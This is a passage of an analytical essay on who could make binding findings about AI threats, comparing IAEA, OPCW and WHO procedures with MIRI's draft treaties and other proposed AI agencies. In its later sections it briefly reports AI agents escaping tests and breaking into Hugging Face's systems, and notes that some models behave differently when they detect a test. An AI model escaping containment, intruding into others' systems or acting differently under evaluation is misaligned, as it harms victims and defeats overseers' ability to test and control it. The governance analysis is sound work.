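Having a stronger AI system than a rival is not coercion, and neither is announcing it, even if the rival is so alarmed that it makes concessions nobody asked for. Governments can exploit this by keeping their threats vague. For example, an official might remark during trade talks that the country's new model is very good at finding weaknesses in power grids. To decide whether this was a threat, a judge would have to consider the timing, the audience and what the government did next. Russia denied threatening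 Ukraine in early 2022 while it was massing troops on the border, but most people understood the buildup as a threat.

### Would a broad definition outlaw ordinary diplomacy?

Governments often pressure one another into agreement by attaching conditions to aid, raising tariffs or blocking entry to organisations. Greece kept Macedonia out of NATO for years, until the country agreed to rename itself North Macedonia. A country's name is one of the clearest examples of a sovereign choice. If severe but lawful pressure counts as coercion, Greece may have broken international law by using a vote it was entitled to use.

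The Friendly Relations Declaration forbids intervention "for any reason whatever", so a broad definition of coercion would seem to condemn sanctions against an invader along with the bullying of a small neighbour. It could also increase the pressure it was supposed to reduce, since a state that calls itself a victim can claim a right to take countermeasures. If an international body could declare that AI-related coercion had occurred, governments might complain to it about every refused export licence and every foreign safety rule their companies disliked.

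Milanovic replies that the rule protects only choices a state is free to make. Russia has no right to invade Ukraine, so sanctions meant to end the invasion do not interfere with such a choice, however severe they are. They may still break other rules, such as those on trade or human rights. The Security Council's sanctions rest on powers that states accepted in the Charter. A high threshold of severity would keep most everyday bargaining from counting as coercion. National courts already distinguish blackmail from hard bargaining without banning negotiation.

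The reply is convincing for sanctions against an invader but less so for Greece, where the answer depends on what "severe" means, and no court has to rule before a state takes countermeasures. The EU's criteria help a little because they include legitimate concerns and earlier attempts to settle the dispute, but ministers from the countries under pressure take part in applying them.

No treaty yet limits the training of powerful AI models, so a state is largely free to allow a project that its neighbours consider dangerous. If the neighbours threatened to cut off the state's supply of chips until it stopped the project, they might be guilty of coercion under a broad definition. The EU regulation's exception for internationally recognised concerns might cover the threat, since it gives peace and security as an example, but the Friendly Relations Declaration contains no such exception. If the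 state had joined a treaty like MIRI's draft, it would be obliged to stop the project, and pressuring it to comply would not be unlawful intervention.

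## Can officials or technical agencies make the finding instead?

Officials and technical agencies already make some of these findings, but governments usually keep either the final decision or control over what follows. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors report on nuclear material, and a board of governments decides whether a state has broken its obligations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but its member states decide what to do about them. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international health emergency even if his advisers disagree, but he can only recommend a response. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General asked for a standing power to convene governments in global crises, but governments did not grant it.

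| Arrangement | Who finds the facts | Who classifies them | Criteria | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspectors | Board of 35 governments, by vote | "Non-compliance", which the Statute does not define | Report to the Security Council, possible loss of membership rights |
| OPCW, for Syria | Investigation team | The team names the attacker, and member states decide whether Syria broke the treaty | "Reasonable grounds" to believe | Possible suspension of treaty rights, referral to the UN |
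| WHO | Governments and WHO staff | Director-General, after consulting a committee | Extraordinary event, risk to other states, possible need for a coordinated response | Non-binding recommendations |
| Emergency Platform (proposed) | No dedicated body | UN Secretary-General, after consultations | "Complex global shock" | A coordinated response by those who choose to take part |

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

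Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, inspectors "shall report" any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred" and reports the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. In practice, the words "it finds" leave the Board to decide whether non-compliance has occurred, although the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the process on paper as "clear, straightforward, and automatic". The Board decides by majority, and no member has a veto.

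The IAEA Statute does not define non-compliance. Inspectors find many breaches, most of which appear only in an annual report, if at all. In the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*, Peter Jenkins, Britain's ambassador to the IAEA until 2006, describes how the staff pick out the serious ones. Judging from past cases, the staff have asked whether the state has made inspection unworkable, whether it has diverted nuclear material or may have done so, and whether anything suggests that it wants a weapon. The staff therefore exercise some discretion before any government votes.

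According to Jenkins, the Board then mainly considers whether the breach matters for international peace and security. Its members have not insisted on proof, and have sometimes acted on reasonable suspicion that a state wanted the capacity to make nuclear weapons. This judgement is quite close to the one the Security Council makes when it decides whether there is a threat to the peace.

Findings of non-compliance are rare. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation counted six cases up to 2022, concerning Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria (VCDNP (2022)). A finding also does not guarantee that the Security Council will act. The Board reported Syria to the Council in 2011 over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier, and the Council took no action.

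### South Korea and Iran

In 2004 inspectors reported that South Korean scientists had carried out undeclared experiments over many years and produced small quantities of fissile material, which can fuel a nuclear explosion. Some of the authorities had at first appeared to conceal the work. The Board expressed concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The experiments had stopped, and the Board accepted the government's assurance that it had not known about them. The Board also saw no evidence that the government wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons. A similar case in Egypt the following year had the same result.

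Iran had hidden a far larger programme, including work on uranium enrichment, for about eighteen years. Inspectors began to report on it in 2003. That October Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections, so the Board held back to give the agreement a chance. Iran resumed part of the work in August 2005. In September the Board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but did not say when it would report this to the Security Council. The delay was meant to put pressure on Iran. The Board sent the report in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December.

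The two countries differed in the scale of the work and in how much the government was involved, which were good reasons to treat them differently. But South Korea was also an American ally, and because the Board does not publish its reasons, a suspicious government can't check which of these facts affected the decision.

An international commission on nuclear disarmament recommended in 2009 that the IAEA keep to technical criteria and leave the political consequences to the Security Council. The standard inspection agreement already contains a possible criterion, which allows the Board to act if the agency is "not able to verify" that a state has not diverted material. Jenkins objects that these words are ambiguous, because they could mean that the state has obstructed the inspectors or simply that the inspectors have too little evidence to clear it. He also thinks a precise definition would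 be risky, since a majority could use it to argue that a serious breach fell outside the wording.

Jenkins doesn't want to give the decision to the Director General either. Mohamed ElBaradei, who held that post in 2005, openly opposed a finding against Iran that year, and Jenkins believes he would never have made one himself. International officials may well be more neutral than governments, but they also have views about diplomacy.

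Jenkins represented Britain on the Board during these cases, so he is defending decisions he took part in. He concedes that a formal finding against South Korea would have been useful, because it would have set a low bar for later cases. This seems right, since the Board could have told the Security Council about both countries, and the Council could have decided that only one needed a response. Jenkins would rather have the Board use its past cases as a loose body of precedent, but he admits that precedents are hard to follow when nobody has written down the reasons.

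### The vote of 12 June 2025

Twenty years after its first finding, the Board made another against Iran. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The Board found that Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations since 2019" constituted non-compliance, according to a Reuters report in the Kyabram Free Press.

The evidence included man-made uranium particles that inspectors had found at several places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. The resolution accuses Iran of cleaning up locations and failing to offer a technically credible explanation (IAEA, 2025). Iran maintained that it had declared everything. All 35 members had the same report from the inspectors, and just over half of them voted for the finding.

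The Board again separated the finding from the report to the Security Council. Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, and the United States later joined in. Gauquelin and Zappei report in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) that the agency has not had access to key nuclear facilities since then. In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3 to order Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026).

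On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. This required a separate resolution (The Express Tribune, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*). The Statute says the Board "shall" make such a report, but doing so took nearly fifteen months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool" that damaged confidence in the agency's impartiality. The timing was certainly political, but that does not change the physical evidence of the particles.

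### Naming those responsible for chemical attacks

The OPCW oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Its fact-finding mission in Syria could say whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. It blamed Syrian government forces for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two others. The investigation's mandate ended in November 2017 after Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed a renewal (SIPRI 2020).

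The supporters of the investigation then took the matter to the OPCW, where Russia has no veto. On 27 June 2018 a special conference of the treaty's members adopted a British draft by 82 votes to 24. McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, records 26 abstentions. The treaty requires two-thirds of those present and voting, excluding abstentions, so the draft passed comfortably. Russia pointed out that 111 of the 193 members had not voted in favour.

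The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, instructs the agency's permanent staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. It also lets a state that is investigating an attack on its own territory ask for expert help in identifying the perpetrators. It does not give the staff a worldwide power to name perpetrators. The Director-General told the members in November 2025 that such a power had been "out of the question" in 2018, and that they would have to decide on other countries case by case (*Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties*, 2025).

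Russia's delegate, Kalamanov (2018), argued in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* that the treaty gives no part of the OPCW the power to assign blame, and that only an amendment could grant it. Any member can block an amendment by voting against it, so requiring one would have given Russia a veto again. He also claimed that attribution belongs to the Security Council because only the Council can coerce states. India also voted against the decision and complained that it gave the Director-General "unprecedented and unchecked powers", according to the Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons*.

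The day before the vote, Britain's foreign secretary told the conference that attribution was clearly within the agency's technical remit and needed no change to the treaty (Johnson, 2018, *Foreign Secretary's speech at the OPCW Special Conference of the States Parties*). The decision itself relies on the conference's duty to oversee the treaty, promote its purpose and review compliance.

In *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* (2020), the legal scholar Alexander Orakhelashvili agrees with Russia's legal position. He argues that a vote, however large, cannot give an organisation a power that its treaty withholds. In his view, the treaty's inspections concern whether a state possesses chemical weapons, not who used them in a particular battle.

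The treaty's text weakens that distinction. Its annex on verification provides for investigations of alleged use and requires inspectors to report anything that might identify a weapon's origin. The 2018 decision cites this requirement. Still, reporting an impurity that points to a particular stockpile is a smaller step than naming an air force, so Orakhelashvili's objection has some force. Russia's claim about the Security Council is less convincing, because saying who carried out an attack does not coerce anyone and UN commissions of inquiry do it regularly. Russia's representative repeated the claim in October 2025, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025).

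### What the investigators could prove

The Director-General set up an Investigation and Identification Team to carry out the decision. The team describes its job as establishing facts and leaves final findings of non-compliance to the member states. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe, which is lower than the standard a criminal court would require.

The team's fifth report (OPCW 2026), issued in January, covers an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine, which broke open near a hospital built into a cave system and injured 35 people whom the team could name. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. Laboratories studied corrosion inside the cylinder and the loss of zinc from its brass valve, partly to test the theory that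 somebody had staged the scene. The OPCW had kept the cylinder in its custody since April 2017.

Even with this evidence, the report appeared more than nine years after the attack. The team cannot compel anyone to hand over information. Syria did not cooperate with it until after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, so the team produced its first four reports without access to the country.

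After the first report blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017, governments took the next steps. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 states, demanded that Syria declare its remaining weapons. The Trench reported a vote of 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons* called the decision the OPCW's "most formal finding" of a violation since the treaty took effect in 1997. When Syria did not comply, the full membership suspended its voting rights in April 2021. This was a mild penalty for gassing civilians, but anything stronger would have needed the Security Council's approval.

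### A health emergency declared by one official

The WHO's International Health Regulations give a single official more power than either weapons agency does. The regulations define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that creates a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response (*Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014*).

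Under Article 12 of the International Health Regulations, the WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an international health emergency after consulting the affected state and a committee of outside experts. The affected state can't block the declaration. The Director-General must consider the information from that state, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and disruption to travel. The regulations give no rule for weighing these against one another. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes the first such declaration, made over swine flu on the day the committee met.

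In 2022 mpox, a viral disease long present in parts of Africa, began to spread in countries where it had rarely occurred. According to the WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022), the committee met on 23 June and advised against declaring an emergency, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, agreed. Countries had reported about 3,000 cases by then. A month later the total was over 16,000, from 75 countries and territories.

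The committee met again on 21 July but could not reach a consensus, WHO (2022) reported. Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Tedros declared an emergency two days later. He had usually followed his committees' advice, but the regulations require him only to consider it.

Supporters and opponents of a declaration had the same case counts. Opponents stressed that most cases were in about a dozen countries, that few patients had died, and that a declaration might stigmatise men who have sex with men, who made up most of the patients. Supporters thought the outbreak met the definition and that the WHO should act while containment was still possible. Epidemiologists can estimate how fast a virus is spreading, but their training does not prepare them to weigh the risk of stigma against the benefit of an earlier warning.

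In October the committee agreed by consensus that mpox still met the criteria, according to the WHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022). That lends some support to Tedros's decision to declare an emergency, although ending one early is a different choice from declaring it. He ended the emergency in May 2023.

### How consistently has the WHO applied its criteria?

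In 2020, the public health researcher Lucia Mullen and her colleagues read 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks and noted which of the three parts of the definition each one relied on. They found that the committees had often interpreted the criteria vaguely, applied them inconsistently, and failed to explain which ones an outbreak met. The study covered only what the committees published, so the members may have reasoned more carefully in private, but a government that has to act on the advice can't see that reasoning.

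The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows the problem. In June 2019 the disease crossed into Uganda, and the committee still advised against declaring an emergency. One of its concerns was that other countries might impose travel and trade restrictions that would hurt the Congolese economy. That concern was reasonable, but under the definition, whether an outbreak is an emergency depends on the outbreak itself, not on whether a declaration would help. The WHO declared an emergency in July, after a case in the city of Goma.

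*From PHEIC to PHECs* reports that critics still question the committees' makeup and how they apply the criteria. It also describes a separate power of the African Union's health agency to declare emergencies for Africa. In August 2024 the agency declared one over a new wave of mpox, a day before the WHO did.

Governments have since added a higher level of alarm. When COVID-19 emerged, the regulations did not define a pandemic, and both the WHO and its members were slow to respond, Think Global Health notes. The amended rules took effect on 19 September 2025 and let the Director-General declare a "pandemic emergency", as reported in MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025). The event must first qualify as an ordinary international emergency. In addition, a communicable disease must:

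- have spread widely within several countries, or be at high risk of doing so
- exceed what their health systems can handle, or be at high risk of doing so
- cause substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so
- require rapid, fair and stronger international action by whole governments and societies

These criteria are more specific than the old ones, but "high risk" and "substantial" still require judgement. They also let the Director-General act on a forecast, before hospitals are full.

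The WHO's recommendations remain non-binding at both levels. In January 2020 it advised against restricting travel over COVID-19, and many governments imposed restrictions anyway. Their non-binding status has not reassured everyone. The United States started the process of amending the regulations, according to Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, but it rejected the result in July 2025, partly because it saw a danger to its sovereignty.

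### The Emergency Platform

In a March 2023 policy brief, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a comparable power for crises of almost any kind. He asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" in response to a "complex global shock", meaning an event that severely disrupts the lives of much of the world's population and has knock-on effects in several sectors. His examples included pandemics, accidents with biological agents and major disruption in cyberspace, so a serious AI incident could have qualified.

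The platform would have been a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others. Guterres would have decided when to start it, after consulting the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, the affected countries and the relevant agencies. He promised that it would run for a limited period and not become a permanent institution. His main argument was that it would help the UN respond faster, since the UN had improvised its responses to COVID-19 and to the food and energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

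Governments would have given their consent before they knew what the crisis was. In the negotiations, several objected that the trigger was vague and that the platform might intrude on national decisions or duplicate the work of the Security Council and bodies such as the WHO. It was reasonable to worry about overlap with the Council, since a war or a financial crash can easily disrupt several sectors at once. The objection about sovereignty was harder to justify, because the platform could not have ordered any government to do anything. Still, a government in trouble may not want outsiders to announce that its crisis is a global one.

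The Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, kept the idea of a complex global shock but not the standing authority. It says an armed conflict is not by itself such a shock, and it makes national consent one of the principles for any response. It asks the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response "within existing authorities" and in consultation with member states. He can therefore still call a meeting about an AI incident, but declaring a shock would not start any agreed procedure.

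### What could an AI inspector measure?

Computing hardware is the closest thing in AI to nuclear material. Inspectors could count advanced chips, put seals on them and check how much electricity a data centre uses. But the same chips can train a dangerous model one month and run a translation service the next, so inspectors would also need to find out what the chips were used for. A finished model, unlike uranium, can also be copied. If a developer secretly copied one to another country, inspectors would find nothing missing at the original site.

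The evidence for a past incident looks more like the OPCW's. Logs can show which commands an agent ran and when, and investigators can compare the developer's records with the victim's. In some ways this is better than the team's evidence from Kafr Zeita. Hugging Face could reconstruct the July break-in action by action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. But a company can delete or alter its logs unless somebody secures a copy quickly, whereas the brass valve from Kafr Zeita was still useful after nine years. An AI inspectorate would therefore need a right to the records, which the OPCW's team has never had.

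Incident reports could be counted like cases of a disease to show whether agents were escaping from tests more often, but the counts would be much less reliable. A laboratory can confirm a case of mpox, but there is no such test for a loss of control, and companies that look harder for incidents would appear to have more. The common definition and reporting system that Bengio requested from the Security Council would help with deciding what counts as a case, but would only partly correct for differences in how hard companies look.

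None of the three agencies has a good equivalent for testing what a model can do. A model that finds a way into a power grid's software during a test has shown that it can, but a failure is weaker evidence, because better instructions or tools might have brought out the ability, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Test results would also be of little help in predicting whether anyone would use the ability to do harm. For an unfinished model, inspectors could often give only a probability with a wide margin of error.

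Someone would then have to decide what probability justifies stopping the project, and how to weigh that risk against the benefits of the finished system. More expertise can narrow the range of estimates, but it cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. The closest precedent is the IAEA Board's treatment of Iran, which it judged on what the country's programme might lead to, without waiting for a weapon. Governments were willing to act on much less than proof in that case, but they voted on the decision themselves instead of leaving it to officials.

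## Who would decide in the AI bodies that have been proposed?

Few of the proposed AI bodies could turn a suspicion into a binding finding. Under a treaty that accompanies a 2025 book, a council of fifteen governments could do so by majority, and six votes might be enough. Under a later draft from MIRI, the United States and China would decide jointly. Another proposal would let technical institutes pause a project. Most of the other agencies would only collect evidence, set standards or call meetings.

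### MIRI's two drafts

Both drafts would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). All member states would meet in a conference at least once a year, and a director-general would run the technical staff. An Executive Council of 15 governments would make findings. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and ten other countries would be elected for two-year terms. Each council member would have one vote and no veto.

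*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025, proposes an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. Both must agree on "all proactive" decisions, and either can veto a decision of the technical staff. There is no conference of all members, and other countries have no vote, though the council can invite some of them to join its discussions. The two powers can amend the agreement for everyone, whereas a single member state could block an amendment to the ISIA treaty.

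The drafters justify the two-member council by pointing out that these countries lead in AI and that a small group can change the rules quickly. More members could join, and each would also get a veto. The drafters compare their council to the IAEA's Board, which oversees nuclear inspections, but that Board decides by majority, like the ISIA's council. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would have no vote. The drafters suggest it could declare itself bound by the agreement anyway, as it did with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

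### A complaint, step by step

Suppose Brazil has satellite images suggesting that an American company is training a model above the agreed limit in a secret data centre.

| Step | ISIA treaty | US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Brazil notifies the United States, the director-general and the council | The same |
| Reply | The United States acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within 5 days | The same |
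| Inspection | A majority of the council must approve | The United States and China must both approve |
| Access to the site | Within 24 hours | The same |
| Finding of a violation | A majority of the council | In practice, both countries |
| Response | Four listed remedies | The same four |

Brazil's own intelligence matters because neither body would have spies, so both would rely on what governments and whistleblowers told them. The drafts include protection and asylum for whistleblowers, but a government with secret evidence could decide whether to share it.

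The drafters took the reply stage from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a clarification, and they think even five days may prove too long. They hope the procedure will be fast enough for countries to wait for a ruling before using force. But the council has no deadline for dealing with a complaint. It can ask the technical staff for more documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a settlement, which could easily take months. The ISIA treaty requires a vote if the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, but that rule seems to cover only changes to technical definitions and safeguards.

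If the American explanation does not satisfy Brazil, Brazil can request a "challenge inspection", a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The council may approve one on "credible information", but neither draft defines the term. While the inspectors wait for access, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Brazil and the United States must both accept the members of the inspection team. The technical staff are supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, but neither draft deals with a country that rejects every name. A country does not have to accept more than twenty challenge inspections a year unless the council raises the limit.

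MIRI's drafts also take challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reverse the default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that vote. MIRI's drafts require the accuser to win a vote before an inspection can go ahead, and the accused can vote if it sits on the council. The convention's default would be better for Brazil, but it would not guarantee that anyone used the procedure. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, possibly because a search that found nothing would have embarrassed the accuser.

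The council then decides whether the United States has broken the treaty. The drafts set no standard of proof and do not require an inspection first. If a project exceeds the training limits without permission, the council must assume that the project is meant to create superintelligence, so Brazil doesn't have to prove what the company intended.

After a finding, the council can:

- require more monitoring or restrictions on AI activities
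- require the country to give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend that member states take Protective Actions, which can include military force

The first two are orders, while individual governments decide whether to impose sanctions or take Protective Actions. The list may not be complete, since both drafts introduce it with "may include". If the United States refused to hand over its chips, neither body would have its own means of taking them. The draft US–China agreement suggests that the council could escalate its recommendations to the UN, but the United States could veto any binding Security Council measure. Both drafts also let a state take Protective Actions based on its own reading of the evidence, without waiting for a finding.

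### Six votes or eight?

The ISIA's council needs two-thirds of its members, or ten, for a quorum. Most decisions then require "a majority", but the treaty does not specify whether that means a majority of all members, of those present, or of those voting. Under the first reading, finding a country in violation would take eight votes. If only ten members attended, it would take six votes under the second reading, and four under the third if four of them abstained.

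The treaty uses the phrase "present and voting" only for technical changes, so the drafters may have intended a stricter rule elsewhere. For challenge inspections, Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which seems to mean eight votes. No such wording applies to findings, so on a literal reading the council might need eight votes to inspect a site but only six to declare a violation. The drafters probably did not intend this. The website describes the treaty as an illustration and says that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law".

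A quorum of ten also gives absent members some power, because the council cannot decide anything if six governments stay away. The five permanent members of the Security Council have no veto on this council, but they could block a decision by staying away if one other government joined them.

The articles on voting, inspections and disputes do not require an accused country to abstain. In a council of fifteen this is a fairly minor flaw, since the United States would still need several allies to defeat Brazil's complaint.

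A bigger problem is that the ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones. Governments have accepted a similar arrangement at the IAEA, but the major powers had little to fear from it. The non-proliferation treaty lets the five permanent members keep their nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections only voluntarily, so the Board's findings are about other countries. The ISIA's inspectors, by contrast, would spend much of their time in the United States and China. Neither country has much reason to let a majority made up of countries without AI industries judge its companies.

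### When the accused can block the finding

The US–China agreement avoids that problem but creates a worse one for Brazil. The United States could refuse to approve the inspection and then refuse to find itself in violation of the agreement. China could do the same, and either could protect a friendly country in the same way. A finding of violation is therefore realistic only against countries that neither power wants to defend.

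The agreement requires consensus for "proactive" decisions but doesn't define the word. A finding that answers Brazil's complaint might count as reactive, in which case the agreement would have no voting rule for findings. This makes no difference while the council has two members, because a majority would also require both votes, but it would matter if the council grew.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on veto powers in AI governance, recommends that AI bodies have rules to stop powerful states from shielding themselves, but the US–China agreement has no such rules.

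The draft relies instead on the United States and China each running their own verification effort. The technical staff would have to give both countries all the information they received, unfiltered. China could therefore conclude, without any finding by the council, that the United States was cheating. This resembles the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, in which each side checked on the other. The arrangement makes sense for two rivals of similar strength, because each can threaten to resume the race. Brazil, for example, would not have the same right to the data and could not make the same threat.

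### Stopping a project without a vote

Both drafts also allow a binding decision without a council vote, but only for projects that a country has declared. Under the US–China agreement, technical staff can order a developer to pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour. The ISIA treaty gives the agency the same power but doesn't specify which part of the agency would use it. This is the fastest way in either draft to act on a suspicion with a binding order, and the standard for using it, "worrisome", is about as vague as "threat to the peace".

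Medium-sized training runs also need permission before they start. Under the ISIA treaty, a run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend its review as often as it likes. A government can appeal to the director-general or the council if the delay is excessive. Under the US–China agreement, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the training in writing, whichever country it is in.

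A Chinese inspector could thus stop a project that the United States had declared, but China could not obtain a finding that the United States was hiding one, because the United States could veto the investigation. The same would apply with the roles reversed. The drafters presumably expect each country's intelligence services to deter the other from cheating, and large data centres are hard to hide, but the rules would still give both countries an incentive to hide projects rather than declare them.

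### Letting technical institutes decide

The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would put experts in charge. Auditors would examine large AI models, their developers' security and how the companies are run. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Several governments, including those of Britain, Japan and Singapore, already have such institutes, mostly to test models and advise on safety, but the treaty would let the institutes make binding decisions.

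However, these are government institutes, and each would be under pressure to protect companies at home. Unless the other institutes could overrule the American one, the United States would again make the final decision on American projects. But Washington would object to being overruled for the same reason it would object to the ISIA.

The result would also depend on whether a model must be shown to be dangerous or its developer must show that it is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a disagreement about this. The researcher Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. His hypothetical example is a controlled trial of whether an AI could help non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

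Whether developers must prove safety or the institutes must prove danger matters considerably because, as Britain's institute has acknowledged, current tests cannot certify that a system is safe. The institutes would probably have to stop nearly every project they reviewed if developers had to prove safety, while most projects would continue if the institutes had to prove danger. Two networks with different rules could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test results, even if they agreed about the science.

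Miotti also co-wrote A Narrow Path, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024. It proposes an international safety commission, a joint research laboratory and a tribunal for disputes. The tribunal would at least let judges, rather than governments with a stake in the outcome, decide disputes. The judges would still need experts to tell them what a model could do, and governments to carry out their rulings.

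### Agencies without the power to make findings

*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), by Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, makes a more modest proposal. It calls for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build the capacity to regulate. The agency would not license every model. Willing countries could start it without waiting for the United States and China. It could tell Brazil a good deal about a model's risks, but it would not give orders to an American company.

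Chesterman and Hall both took part in the UN's advisory body on AI. In its final report, published in September 2024, the body did not yet recommend creating an agency with enforcement powers, but it thought states might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. This was reasonable in 2024, before AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. But before the agency could exist, governments would have to agree that the risks had become serious enough, which is itself a judgement about a threat.

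According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Robinson proposed in 2025 that the United States and China immediately negotiate to set up an initial agency under the UN by 2028.

The incidents of summer 2026 led to several new proposals. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a body that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). If companies had a duty to report, such a registry could have established the facts of the Hugging Face break-in without relying on OpenAI to come forward. Somebody else would decide how to respond to an incident.

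The September call led by Finland and Norway also asks for mandatory independent testing before companies deploy new models, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). More than 30 political leaders had endorsed it by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarizes a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. LaForge and Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, could help enforce such a system by refusing market access to companies that did not allow testing and independent audits.

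The governments in the group could then make a finding that hurt an American company without Washington's consent. Such a finding would work best on companies that need foreign customers. It would do less about models used only inside a company, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a commentary by a former OECD chief of staff, notes that governments have created new bodies quickly when they wanted to. They set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, for example, to combat money laundering. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat those countries with more caution even though the lists are not binding. An AI body could similarly name governments that refuse to investigate incidents. This would work only if investors and customers took the list seriously, and so far they have readily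 ignored the risks of American AI.

### The case against an agency

The United States opposes any global regulator for AI. Michael Kratsios argued at the Security Council that prosperity would come from sovereign nations and responsible companies, MeriTalk reports. President Trump told the General Assembly that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The United States also planned to press the other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026).

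Trump gave a more specific reason after meeting Xi Jinping in September. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to The Irish Times. This is a serious objection to both MIRI drafts, since inspectors who check what a company is training may also learn its methods. The US–China agreement's drafters admit that it would give up the American lead, could leak sensitive information and would deprive people of useful AI. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Trump dismisses such warnings, so a better voting rule would not resolve his disagreement with them.

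The sovereignty argument is stronger against the ISIA treaty, which would let other countries outvote the United States, than against the later agreement, which would let the United States block any finding. Even so, it is hard to imagine an American president letting Chinese inspectors decide which AI training may start in Texas.

Report notes that Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said in October that the EU's existing AI Act could deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. The Act gives regulators power over companies that sell AI in Europe, but little over a foreign data centre whose models never reach the European market.

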